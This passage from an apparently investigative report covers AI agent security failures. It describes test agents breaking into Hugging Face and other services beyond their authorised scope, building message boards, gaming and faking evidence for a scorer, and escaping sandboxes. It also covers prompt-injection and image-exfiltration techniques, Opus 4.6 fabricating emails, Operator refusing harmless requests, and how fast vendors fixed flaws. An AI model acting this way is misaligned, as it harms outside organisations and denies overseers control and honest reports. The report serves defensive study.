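Trail of Bits recommends extending the same-origin policy to agents. Roesner and Kohlbrenner suggest a separate agent for each site, with the browser tracking where information came from and limiting where it can go. But an agent has to carry information between sites to compare prices in two shops or copy a flight from an email into a calendar. The browser would have to allow those transfers while blocking an attacker's, and neither proposal yet has a settled way to tell them apart. Kohlbrenner said that, for now, browser agents "aren't ready for the public".

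OpenAI told reporters that it had strengthened Atlas earlier in 2026, after Zenity's January report, and that the same protections covered browsing in its new ChatGPT app (The Indian Express' *Could hackers use AI agents to spam your WhatsApp contacts?* (2026)). It had already decided to close Atlas on 9 August and replace it with the app and a ChatGPT extension for Chrome. The extension brings OpenAI closer to the design that worried the Washington researchers in Claude's case, though its risk will depend on the permissions OpenAI gives it.

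## What went wrong when agents ran for hours with a path to the internet?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part over three days. Unlike in the attacks on browser agents, no attacker had planted text for them to read. Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible.

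### The test

In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI says the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent receives software with a specified flaw and has to develop a working attack on it. The agent proves its success by retrieving a hidden string called a flag. To measure its models' full capabilities, OpenAI switched off the filters that block dangerous cyber requests in its public products.

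Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. About 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use with the filters on.

Each agent worked in a sandbox with no direct internet connection. It installed software from an internal package server running Artifactory, which could fetch packages from outside. Thousands of agents shared this server. They could leave messages for one another on it, and a flaw in it could give them a path to the internet.

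Some of the tasks were probably impossible. Over many attempts, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898.

### Warnings from May to July

On 8 May an agent in a training run needed files from Google Drive that its sandbox couldn't reach. It tried to break out through the package server and failed. Four days later another agent left a note on the server asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the server as an improvised message board.

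| Date | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the package server | An internal team noticed some of the activity around this time, but the runs went on |
| 27 June | Scanned the research network | Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the package server, which they had controlled as administrators since late June | Took the server offline, rebuilt it without the shared login, and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
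| 8–13 July | Reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect it until the following week |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the signs could have triggered an earlier response. When staff rebuilt the server, the leaders responsible for incidents did not understand the significance of the message board. The rebuild erased the board, but the research model had trained during the weeks when the board and internet path were available, and its agents set up a new board within two days.

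### The break-in

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to OpenAI's offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on the new board and more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July.

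Once online, some agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold material related to their tasks. On 10 July, one of them found 14 working logins that Hugging Face users had exposed in a public dataset, and posted them to the board. The next day, an agent made Hugging Face's servers return internal files. By that afternoon, another agent was running its own commands on the servers, and hundreds of agents had stopped other work to join in.

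The agents ran code on 41 of the machines behind Hugging Face's dataset service and copied four private code repositories. They went from running commands on one machine to having administrator access across several of the company's clusters in less than 13 hours. They also took over a customer's workspace at the cloud company Modal and used it as a staging post. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's models hacked four other services in all.

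Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. Many had already stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. METR could not establish why, but thought an outside process had probably ended them.

### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had caught an attack "by an autonomous AI agent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected.

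An alert at OpenAI on 19 July led the company to link its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. Agents in separate test runs had broken into OpenAI's own systems, in one case by reusing key material that earlier agents had left on the package server. While cleaning up on 20 July, staff found Hugging Face logins among the agents' stored files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those logins after the attack, and its investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's server. OpenAI made the connection public on 21 July.

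### What the agents were after

OpenAI initially said that the models were only trying to solve the evaluation. On 29 July, Fortune (2026) described them as looking for answers and suggested that they might not have considered this cheating. It quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

METR's investigators studied about 1,300 transcripts and reached a different conclusion on both points. The transcripts include each agent's chain of thought, the text a model produces while working through a problem. The agents worked out early on how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and inferred that a scorer would check whether they had obtained the flag through the specified flaw. Hundreds of them therefore looked for ways to fool the scorer, which led to the attack on Hugging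 Face.

METR had AI agents classify 100 of the attackers that joined during the busiest hour. About 60% were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, and about 30% were mainly looking for solutions or records of other attempts. The investigators had no time to check the labels closely, and they note that the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

As METR understands it, OpenAI's version of the test had no such scorer. An agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had calculated.

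The agents often wrote that their actions were outside their task. One noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another called the attack malicious and stayed out of it. A third decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, but kept using the login it had taken. METR found that such hesitation very rarely changed what the agents did. Of those that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined.

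Some agents with little budget left took part in experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks, so that the others could learn from the results. About 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that agents had faked, apparently as small tests of a way to mislead the automated scorer. In the cases METR saw, the agents' reasoning about altering transcripts was about the scorer, never human reviewers.

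These findings rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, because there was too much text for the investigators to read themselves. They caught it making errors and adopting the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. OpenAI agreed on the scope with the investigators and could remove confidential material, though METR says the report notes any removal important to the conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

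### Open doors and the choice to use them

OpenAI's test setup was partly to blame. OpenAI treated the sandboxes as closed even though they all connected to a server that could reach the internet, and it gave persistent agents tasks that might have no solution.

The gap in the sandbox does not explain what the agents did with it. Their instructions allowed them to exploit only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail, so breaking into another company's servers went beyond the task. Fixing the sandbox would have prevented this attack, but the model would still have tended to do the same in the next environment with a gap.

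OpenAI traced some of that tendency to reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a good score. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to read the original, copied it and received a reward. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular time, which the site's interface didn't allow, so it took control of the machine to change the time. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model.

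Impossible tasks made the problem worse. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. This fits the earlier case in which an OpenAI model spent an hour looking for a way out of its sandbox to post results on GitHub.

Instructions seem to matter as well. After the incident, OpenAI reran ExploitGym with the software and standing instructions from its public products, and the tendency to attack outside systems fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary and designed them after it knew which behaviour to look for.

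### Anthropic and other testers

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the company had misconfigured the tests. A malicious package that Mythos 5 uploaded to PyPI, the public library of Python software, ran on 15 systems.

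Misconfigured tests make responsibility harder to assign. If a tester tells an agent to attack a fictional company but mistakenly leaves the sandbox connected to the internet, the agent can harm a real company while following its instructions. The ExploitGym agents, by contrast, did what their instructions prohibited. Anthropic's response covered both tester mistakes and agent violations. It halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

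The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs, so at most about one run in six included one. METR, citing the institute's incident report, notes that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* lists Google among the companies whose models have reportedly misbehaved.

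### The summer pauses

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack. It removed the package server from the test environment and moved the agents into virtual machines. OpenAI said in an August post that it had also immediately paused its most advanced models in research runs where they could execute code.

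OpenAI then suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release, and held back its largest planned run for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* attributes these decisions to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that the upcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of cyber ability on OpenAI's own scale. The large run restarted on 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra*.

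OpenAI also extended its chain-of-thought monitoring to the training and testing of its most advanced models. If staff receive a serious alert and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company says this monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible because the agents wrote openly about their plans, but monitoring depends on agents continuing to do so.

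### The escape of 20 September

By September OpenAI had removed live internet access from the training of its most advanced models, and agents practised instead on an "offline world" of saved web pages. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that on 20 September an agent in training got past this restriction through a configuration error and reached an outside company's chatbot.

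The agent exploited a configuration error that OpenAI had made. OpenAI paused training again and stopped its staff from using the most capable models with tools. An Associated Press report that month instead tied the pause to summer incidents in which OpenAI's agents probed US government websites.

OpenAI then set teams of its strongest models to attack its own defences. After July it had cut most outbound connections from the training environment but kept a few, for purposes such as logging and authentication. The attacking agents found weaknesses in "almost every one" of the remaining services. They also escaped from virtual machines and found ways to pass messages between agents that were supposed to be isolated. One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much web software uses. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that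 Brotli's developers had corrected the code in February, without knowing it was a security problem, but had not released a new version.

Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI announced this on 23 October. It said its agents had found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit or that the monitors would catch.

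ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Is Now Training Its Most Advanced Models Without The Internet* (2026) reproduces a company statement showing that the September escape was from a training environment that was already offline. Going offline therefore removed the easy route out, and the protection gained since the escape comes from repairs and continued attempts to break out. In *Securing our frontier model training environment*, OpenAI says it has strengthened containment for testing as well as training.

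In a separate review published on 22 October, METR and Redwood reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches.

OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The figure does not show how serious each case was, and some may have involved little more than a request to a website.

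### What OpenAI held back

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In September, according to Reuters, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, lists the model among those the company was holding back to meet its safety standards.

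OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, argues that developers should have to document why a run is safe before continuing any reinforcement learning on their most advanced models. The November post adds that the Hugging Face incident showed why sandboxing alone is not enough. OpenAI now monitors every internal use of these models with tools. It will keep their training offline until its other safeguards "justify broader internet access", but it has not said what would meet that condition.

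## Does a model fail in new ways when only its access changes?

OpenAI now trains its most advanced models offline so that a misbehaving agent can reach fewer outside systems. Access affects which mistakes a model can make, since a model with no email tool can't email the wrong person. A stronger claim is that the same model also behaves differently once it has tools, for instance by doing things it refuses to do in a chat. If that is true, testing a model as a chatbot won't reveal how it will act as an agent.

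Testing the stronger claim requires comparisons that change either the access or the model and keep the other fixed. Clean comparisons are rare because people who add a tool usually also change the prompt, the training or the attacker.

### Refusals that lapse outside the chat

Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents*, collected 100 harmful requests and wrote each in two versions, one for chat and one for a browser agent. In one pair, the user asks the chat model for an email that would persuade someone to reveal their social security number, and asks the agent to write that email to a particular address. GPT-4o attempted 12% of the requests in chat and 74% when it was operating a browser, although nobody had disguised the requests.

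The gap varied by model. An agent built on GPT-4 Turbo attempted 67% of the browser requests, while agents built on Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1, which had the smallest gaps, attempted 11% and 10%. Some agents wrote that they couldn't help and then carried on with the task. To test whether long inputs alone caused the gap, the researchers put a Wikipedia page of about 25,000 tokens before each chat request. Only Gemini became more compliant.

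These requests are deliberate misuse, which falls outside the seven classes of failure. They are still relevant to the question because developers train models to refuse and mostly test those refusals in chat.

Chiang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?*, turned a GPT-4o chatbot into a web agent one part at a time to look for the cause of the vulnerability. They tried each of ten harmful requests three times.

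| Set-up | Outright refusals |
|---|---|
| Chatbot | 30 of 30 |
| Request also placed in the system prompt | 28 of 30 |
| Model also chooses its actions one step at a time | 22 of 30 |
| Browser added, with a record of pages and past actions | 16 of 30 |

Of the 14 lost refusals, eight were lost before the model had a browser, because of how the wrapper arranged the text and split up the work. The browser and its history accounted for the other six. Ten requests are too few for precise shares, though, and a different order of steps might have divided the losses differently.

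The team also moved the agent from imitation websites to real ones. Outright refusals fell to three of 30, but the agent completed the harmful task only once, compared with ten times on the imitations. Real pages were apparently too complicated for it, so its poor ability limited the harm even though it refused less often.

The content a tool returns can also matter more than the tool call itself. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026), the probability that the small model Qwen-2.5-7B would begin with a refusal fell from 0.83 to 0.18 after it fetched a web page on the subject of the harmful request. When the same call returned an unrelated page of the same length, the probability was 0.77. All 50 requests had already shown the effect, so the drop would probably be smaller for a typical request.

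*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, October 2026) is a replication with newer models. It gave five open models tools for finance, healthcare, education and law. For each harmful request that a model had refused in chat, it tested whether the matching request with tools led to a forbidden call, such as one that left out a required authorisation. This happened for 10% of the refused requests with Command R 7B and 52% with Qwen3-14B. The largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, was in between at 23%, so size did not predict the result.

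Command R's low figure is less reassuring than it looks, because the model called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests and every one of those calls was unsafe. The comparison with chat is also imperfect, because only the prompts with tools named particular tools. Compared with a neutral prompt, adding safety reminders to the system prompt cut Llama's rate from 37% to 11% but Qwen's only from 63% to 39%.

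Gupta and colleagues then examined a pattern of internal activity associated with refusing. It was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available, and in all five, weaker activity predicted an unsafe call. But restoring the pattern to its chat level prevented 13% to 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, mostly by stopping the model from using any tool. The weaker activity explains part of the unsafe behavior, and the rest is still unexplained.

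Coding agents show a milder version of the effect. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) cites a test by Saha and colleagues in which attacks on a model's refusals succeeded 1.6 times as often, on average, when the model was put inside a coding agent.

### Prompt injection in different settings

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, seems to offer a good comparison of prompt injection under two kinds of access. Anthropic tested the model with Shade, an adaptive automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan. In a coding environment, Shade failed in all 200 attempts. In a graphical interface, where Claude worked from the screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time with no added safeguards. After 200 attempts, Shade had succeeded at least once for 78.6% of its goals without added safeguards and 57.1% with Anthropic's safeguards on.

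The attacker had changed as well as the system, though VentureBeat described this as the "same attack" moved to a graphical system. Opus 4.5, the previous model, had already blocked every attack in the older computer-use test when it reasoned at length before acting, so Anthropic asked Gray Swan for a stronger attacker. Opus 4.6 also blocked every attack from the older attacker when it used the longer reasoning. Without it, the attack success rate was 7.14% after 200 attempts. The percentages after 200 attempts are all multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests that the test had only 14 goals. If so, 7.14% was one goal and 78.6% was 11.

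Changing the test can change the result as much as changing the access. The February card reported that attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded in 2.06% of browser scenarios without safeguards. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of outside notes on Anthropic's card for the later Claude Mythos Preview, lists the same model at 80.41%, also in a browser without safeguards. The later test must therefore have been far harder.

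A graphical interface may well be more dangerous than a code editor. Anthropic's *Prompt injection defenses* points out that a browser agent can visit addresses, fill in forms, click buttons and download files, all of which an attacker can exploit. But the gap between 0% and 78.6% doesn't show how much of the danger comes from the interface.

The same card has better evidence on acting outside the task. Opus 4.6 sometimes took risky steps without permission in both coding and graphical tasks. Instructions to check with the user reduced this in coding. In graphical tasks that Anthropic had deliberately made impossible, the model kept improvising even when its instructions discouraged it. When asked to forward an email that wasn't in the inbox, it sometimes wrote one with invented information and sent it. When asked to tag an issue in a repository that didn't exist, it created the repository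 and the issue. Anthropic also found the model more willing to help with harmful requests in a graphical interface than in conversation.

According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), about 0.05% of attacks typed by the user worked against GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 3.77% of attacks hidden in emails, web pages, files and other tool results. The tools alone can't explain this gap, because the two tests used different attacks. An automated attacker called GPT-Red wrote the typed ones, and OpenAI had used its attacks to train GPT-5.6.

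### Operator against GPT-4o

Operator suggests that more access does not always make a model more dangerous. OpenAI built it on GPT-4o and tested whether it could acquire money and computing power by itself, but it often did worse than GPT-4o on the test's component tasks. On the Bitcoin wallet task, more detailed prompts raised Operator's success rate from 10% to 30%, compared with 86% for GPT-4o. Operator never found a login key stored on the computer, which GPT-4o found in 32% of attempts. In another test, Operator reached the page with a requested DNA sequence in all ten attempts but never reported the sequence correctly.

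Operator could have copied and pasted such strings, but it almost always read them off the screen. It did much better on one task when given a login key and detailed prompts. In 80% of attempts, it set up a server that passed requests to OpenAI's models without checking who was using it. GPT-4o, with the key but not the detailed prompts, did this in 18%. Using a screen and mouse instead of text commands gave Operator access to more programs but made it less precise in using them.

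Operator also refused more requests, including many harmless ones that GPT-4o accepted. On a harder set of harmful requests, it responded safely 92% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. Kumar and colleagues found the reverse when they put GPT-4o in a browser. OpenAI attributes Operator's results to its decision to make the model cautious. The company had also trained Operator further, first on specialised data that included human demonstrations and then with reinforcement learning, so Operator and GPT-4o were no longer the same model.

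Because of that extra training, the comparison is a poor test of access alone, but it is useful evidence about refusals. In OpenAI's own test, Operator refused 97% of requests for illicit activities, while the GPT-4o browser agent in the 2024 experiment had attempted 74 of 100 harmful tasks. The tests differ, so the figures don't measure the effect of the training, but they suggest that developers can train a model to refuse in a new setting as well as in chat. Kumar and colleagues had proposed that browser agents attempted harmful tasks because refusal training contained few examples of browser tasks.

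### The same access, different models

Models given the same access can also behave very differently. In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people install) more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

The two models ranked in the opposite order in OpenAI's tests. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI's finding that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI concludes in Astra's system card that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope.

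Both results could be accurate. A supply-chain attack takes several steps, so how often a model carries one out depends partly on skill, and Sol may have been less able to finish one. Astra may also have learned to respect a clearly stated target in the kinds of task OpenAI trained and tested it on, without carrying that over to the institute's simulation. Distinguishing between these explanations would require counting the attacks each model began as well as those it completed.

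The institute's earlier incident, in which agents acted on the real internet, also involved more than one model. UK AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining 44 runs had none. Both models had live internet access, but Mythos 5 broke the limits in about 21% of its runs and Sol in about 3%.

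Even so, the set-up made trouble more likely. OpenAI reports that nobody had told the agents how they could and couldn't use the open internet, and the institute named this as a possible contributing cause. Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given that the agents had live internet access and no cyber filters.

A narrower test produced much smaller differences. The institute had agents look for hidden strings in simulated systems, with rules about which methods they could use. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives cheating rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The oldest of the three OpenAI models had the highest rate, so cheating did not simply increase with ability. All five models cheated, which suggests that the task encouraged rule-breaking.

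### Which failures depend on access

Setting these comparisons beside the earlier incidents gives a rough division of the seven classes:

| Failure | Depends on | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from a malicious tool | Mainly access | The altered email server copied messages without any mistake by the model |
| Leaking private data | Both | An outsider needs a way to get data out, but models with the same tools leaked at very different rates |
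| Following instructions found in content | Both | The content has to reach the model, and on the same computer-use test a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time against Opus 4.6 and 0.43% against Mythos Preview |
| Running an attacker's code | Both | The agent needs a way to run programs, and GPT-4's copying errors slowed attackers in 2023 |
| Destructive mistakes | Both | Access sets the possible damage, while the model affects how often mistakes happen |
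| Acting outside the task | Both | The agent needs an opening as well as the skill and persistence to use it |
| Unstable behaviour towards users | Mainly the model | Microsoft's chatbot was already hostile in India before there was any leak for it to read about |

None of the classes depends on capability alone. Models often differed because of their training, as Operator and GPT-4o did in their refusals despite sharing a base model. A more capable model can therefore be safer with a given tool if its developer trained it for that tool, or more dangerous if the developer trained it only to refuse in conversation.

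This supports the proposal by Sharkey and colleagues to audit a system whenever its access widens, even if the model is the same. The audit has to use the new tools, because repeating the chat test on GPT-4o would have given 12% again, while its browser agent was attempting 74%.

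## Who found the failures first, and how long did fixes take?

People outside the AI companies were the first to publicly demonstrate each of the 13 failures below. Developers had tested some systems with their new tools before release, as OpenAI did with plugins and Operator.

The table covers only attacks, because accidents such as the PocketOS deletion rarely have a report date. "Warned" means the developer had publicly described the danger beforehand. A dash means the published accounts give no date or mention no warning.

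| Failure | Launch | Warned | First public demonstration | Reported | Fixed | Still open after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat reveals its hidden instructions | 7 Feb 2023 | – | 8 Feb 2023, user | In public | Apparently by 10 Feb 2023 | Possibly other wordings |
| Bing Chat obeys hidden text on a page | 7 Feb 2023 | – | By 1 Mar 2023, academics | – | – | Still worked in April 2023 |
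| Auto-GPT runs a web page's code | 30 Mar 2023 | In general terms | 29 Jun 2023, security firm | 14 Jun 2023 | 28 Jun 2023 | The injection itself |
| ChatGPT plugins leak an email | 12 May 2023 | Yes | 19 May 2023, independent researcher | – | By Zapier, undated | Other plugins |
| Bard leaks a conversation | Sep 2023 | – | After 19 Oct 2023, independent researcher | 19 Sep 2023 | By 19 Oct 2023 | The injection itself |
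| Microsoft 365 Copilot leaks company data | Nov 2023 | Had a filter | 11 Jun 2025, security firm | Jan 2025 | May 2025 | Strangers' emails reach the model |
| ChatGPT's memory is poisoned and leaks chats | Feb 2024 | – | May 2024, independent researcher | Jun 2024 | Sep 2024 | Planting false memories |
| Claude's computer use runs an attacker's commands | 22 Oct 2024 | Yes | 24 Oct 2024, security firm | – | – | Partly, after later filters |
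| MCP tool descriptions carry hidden orders | Nov 2024 | – | Apr 2025, security firm | – | – | Depends on the application |
| Operator types private data into a hostile page | 23 Jan 2025 | Yes | Feb 2025, independent researcher | About three weeks earlier | Within about two weeks | Unknown |
| Claude Code leaks secrets through DNS | Feb 2025 | – | Aug 2025, independent researcher | – | Within two weeks of the report | The injection itself |
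| Comet gives away a user's account | Jul 2025 | – | 20 Aug 2025, rival company | 25 Jul 2025 | Not fully by 20 Aug 2025 | The same kind of attack |
| Atlas obeys text in a Google Doc | 21 Oct 2025 | Yes | 21 Oct 2025, users | In public | – | – |

### From launch to demonstration

Independent researchers found five of the 13 failures, security companies (counting Brave as one) found five, users found two and academics found one. Rehberger made all five of the independent finds, though he credits Joseph Thacker and Kai Greshake with helping on Bard.

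The median gap between launch and first public demonstration was about a month for the 12 failures where it can be estimated. Some dates are known only to the month, so the median could be anywhere from 24 to 43 days. Launch here means the date ordinary customers got the feature. Counting from the limited plugin test of March 2023 instead would raise the median to about a month and a half. Bard is excluded because it is unclear when Rehberger first showed that attack in public.

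OpenAI and Anthropic had clearly warned about four of the failures but released the products without a defence that stopped them. Outsiders demonstrated the failure in Atlas within hours of launch, in Claude's computer use after two days, in the plugins after a week and in Operator after three to five weeks.

Microsoft 365 Copilot had the longest gap, about 19 months. Aim Security's researchers spent roughly three months learning how Copilot worked before they could attack it, according to Goldman's *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (2025). The product was also sold to businesses, so fewer people could experiment with it at home. The long gap doesn't show that Copilot was safe, since it had been searching mailboxes that strangers could write to all along.

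### From report to fix

For six of the failures, the time between report and fix is known or estimated. Fixes for Auto-GPT, Operator and Claude Code took two weeks or less, judging by the dates. The Bard fix took at most 30 days, the fix for ChatGPT's memory leak about three months, and the Copilot fix about four. The median is about three weeks.

Goldman puts the Copilot delay at five months, which Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss called very long for a flaw of this kind. Microsoft tried a fix in April 2025 but found further problems in May. Gruss thought some of the time was spent finding the right teams at Microsoft and explaining a new type of flaw to them.

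The other seven rows have no usable interval. People published the Bing instructions and the Atlas trick without reporting them privately first, and the accounts of four others lack a date for the report, the fix or both. In the seventh, Chaikin and Sahib found Comet still vulnerable after Perplexity's repairs. Depending on which event counts as the fix, Perplexity took two days, 19 days or some longer, unmeasured time. Leaving unfinished repairs out of the median makes vendors look faster than they are.

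The timeline for the next reports to browser companies also has no fix dates. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Sahib describe how text too faint for a person to see in a screenshot could direct Comet. They told Perplexity on 1 October 2025 and published 20 days later. They gave Fellou, another agentic browser, 62 days before publishing their finding that it sent a page's text to its model as soon as the user asked it to visit the page.

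### One flaw in seven products

The image leak, which sends chat text out inside an image's URL, allows a fairer comparison because many products had the same flaw. Rehberger reported it to one vendor after another and published dates for the products below.

| Product | Reported | Fixed by | Days | What the vendor changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 12 Jul 2023 | 26 Jul 2023 | 14 | The user must click before an image loads |
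| Bard | 19 Sep 2023 | 19 Oct 2023 | 30 | Unclear, apparently a filter on image addresses |
| Google Vertex AI | 30 Aug 2023 | 19 Oct 2023 | 50 | Not stated |
| Bing Chat | 8 Apr 2023 | 15 Jun 2023 | 68 | Images load only from a few Microsoft addresses |
| GitHub Copilot Chat | 25 Feb 2024 | 12 Jun 2024 | 108 | Images in replies no longer appear |
| Google NotebookLM | 4 Dec 2023 | 19 Apr 2024 | 137 | Not stated |
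| ChatGPT, web version | 9 Apr 2023 | 21 Dec 2023 | 256 | A server checks each image address |

The median is 68 days. The figures for Bard, Vertex AI and Copilot Chat are upper limits, because the vendors confirmed those fixes only after Rehberger asked.

Repair difficulty can't explain why fixes took anywhere from 14 to 256 days. Anthropic reproduced the problem within six days and then stopped Claude from loading images automatically, according to Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed*. Rehberger did not think this was a perfect fix, but it stopped the silent data theft. OpenAI instead marked his report "won't fix", according to Embrace The Red's *Data Exfiltration Vulnerabilities in LLM apps (Bing Chat, ChatGPT, Claude)*, and most of its delay came from that decision.

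Google's response times varied across the three reports. Embrace The Red's *Google Cloud Vertex AI* records that Google accepted the Vertex AI report in 22 minutes and paid Rehberger a reward before he learned of any fix. Google confirmed the NotebookLM flaw but had taken no visible action after 132 days, so Rehberger published it. Five days later Google had a fix in place, according to an update to Embrace The Red's *Bobby Tables but with LLM Apps* (2024). Publication also seems to have sped up OpenAI's removal of the Chat with Code plugin, which came hours after the problem reached the front page of Hacker News.

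Google fixed the image leak in Colab, its service for writing and running code, before it became a serious risk. The leak was minor at first because Colab's assistant did not yet read the contents of a user's notebook. Rehberger predicted that Google would add this ability and reported the leak straight away. By the time the assistant could read notebooks, the automatic leak no longer worked, according to Embrace The Red.

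### What the fixes closed

A fix may block one instance of an attack, such as one route for stealing data from one product, or a whole class of attacks. Each dated fix in the first table blocked one instance and left prompt injection possible. For example, Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* shows that a web page could still plant false memories after OpenAI repaired the memory leak. OpenAI had given memory to all free and paying ChatGPT users at the start of that month, according to The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024).

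Even image leaks, a narrower problem, had no common fix. Bard allowed images only from approved addresses, roughly the protection Microsoft had given Bing Chat, but Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard* shows how Rehberger got around it. The approved list broadly covered Google's own domains, and Google lets anyone run small programs on one of them, so he collected the stolen text there. In August 2025, more than two years after Rehberger's first reports, Willison's *The Summer of Johann* listed a version in which the code editor Cursor leaked data through images embedded in diagrams.

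Fixes made after accidents sometimes covered a wider range of mistakes. After the PocketOS case, Railway made deletions reversible, which protects customers from mistakes by any agent or employee. Railway did this by changing ordinary software, without having to make any model more reliable.

### Compared with ordinary software

The two tables give 12 repair times, counting Bard once, with a median of about two months. *SoK*, a preprint (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), gives figures for conventional software. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to vendors, allows vendors 120 days to release a fix. In a sample of 1,417 of its advisories, the median time to a released fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Chrome fixed flaws reported by outsiders faster, in a median of 50 days from 2020 to 2023, 44 in 2025 and between 36 and 45 in 2026.

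AI vendors therefore fixed reported flaws faster than the vendors in the Zero Day Initiative's figures, but somewhat more slowly than Chrome. The result is modest because most of the AI products run on the vendor's own servers, where one change can protect every customer. Twelve cases are also too few for a firm comparison, and each set of figures includes only completed fixes.

Ordinary patches can be incomplete too. Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes did not fully remove the flaw. At least two of the 13 repairs here, ChatGPT's image check and Perplexity's first patch, were also incomplete. The larger difference is that completely fixing a memory error in Chrome stops the input that triggered it from working, whereas an attacker whose image leak is blocked can keep the same injected instructions and look for another way to send the data out.

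### Where a finder can report

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the policies of 264 companies that build AI products and found that 36% had no channel for reporting flaws. Only 18%, or 48 companies, mentioned AI risks in their policies. Of the policies that dealt with AI, 90% accepted reports of attempts to copy a model, 71% accepted reports of prompt injection, and 27% accepted reports of jailbreaking, which means getting a model to ignore its safety rules.

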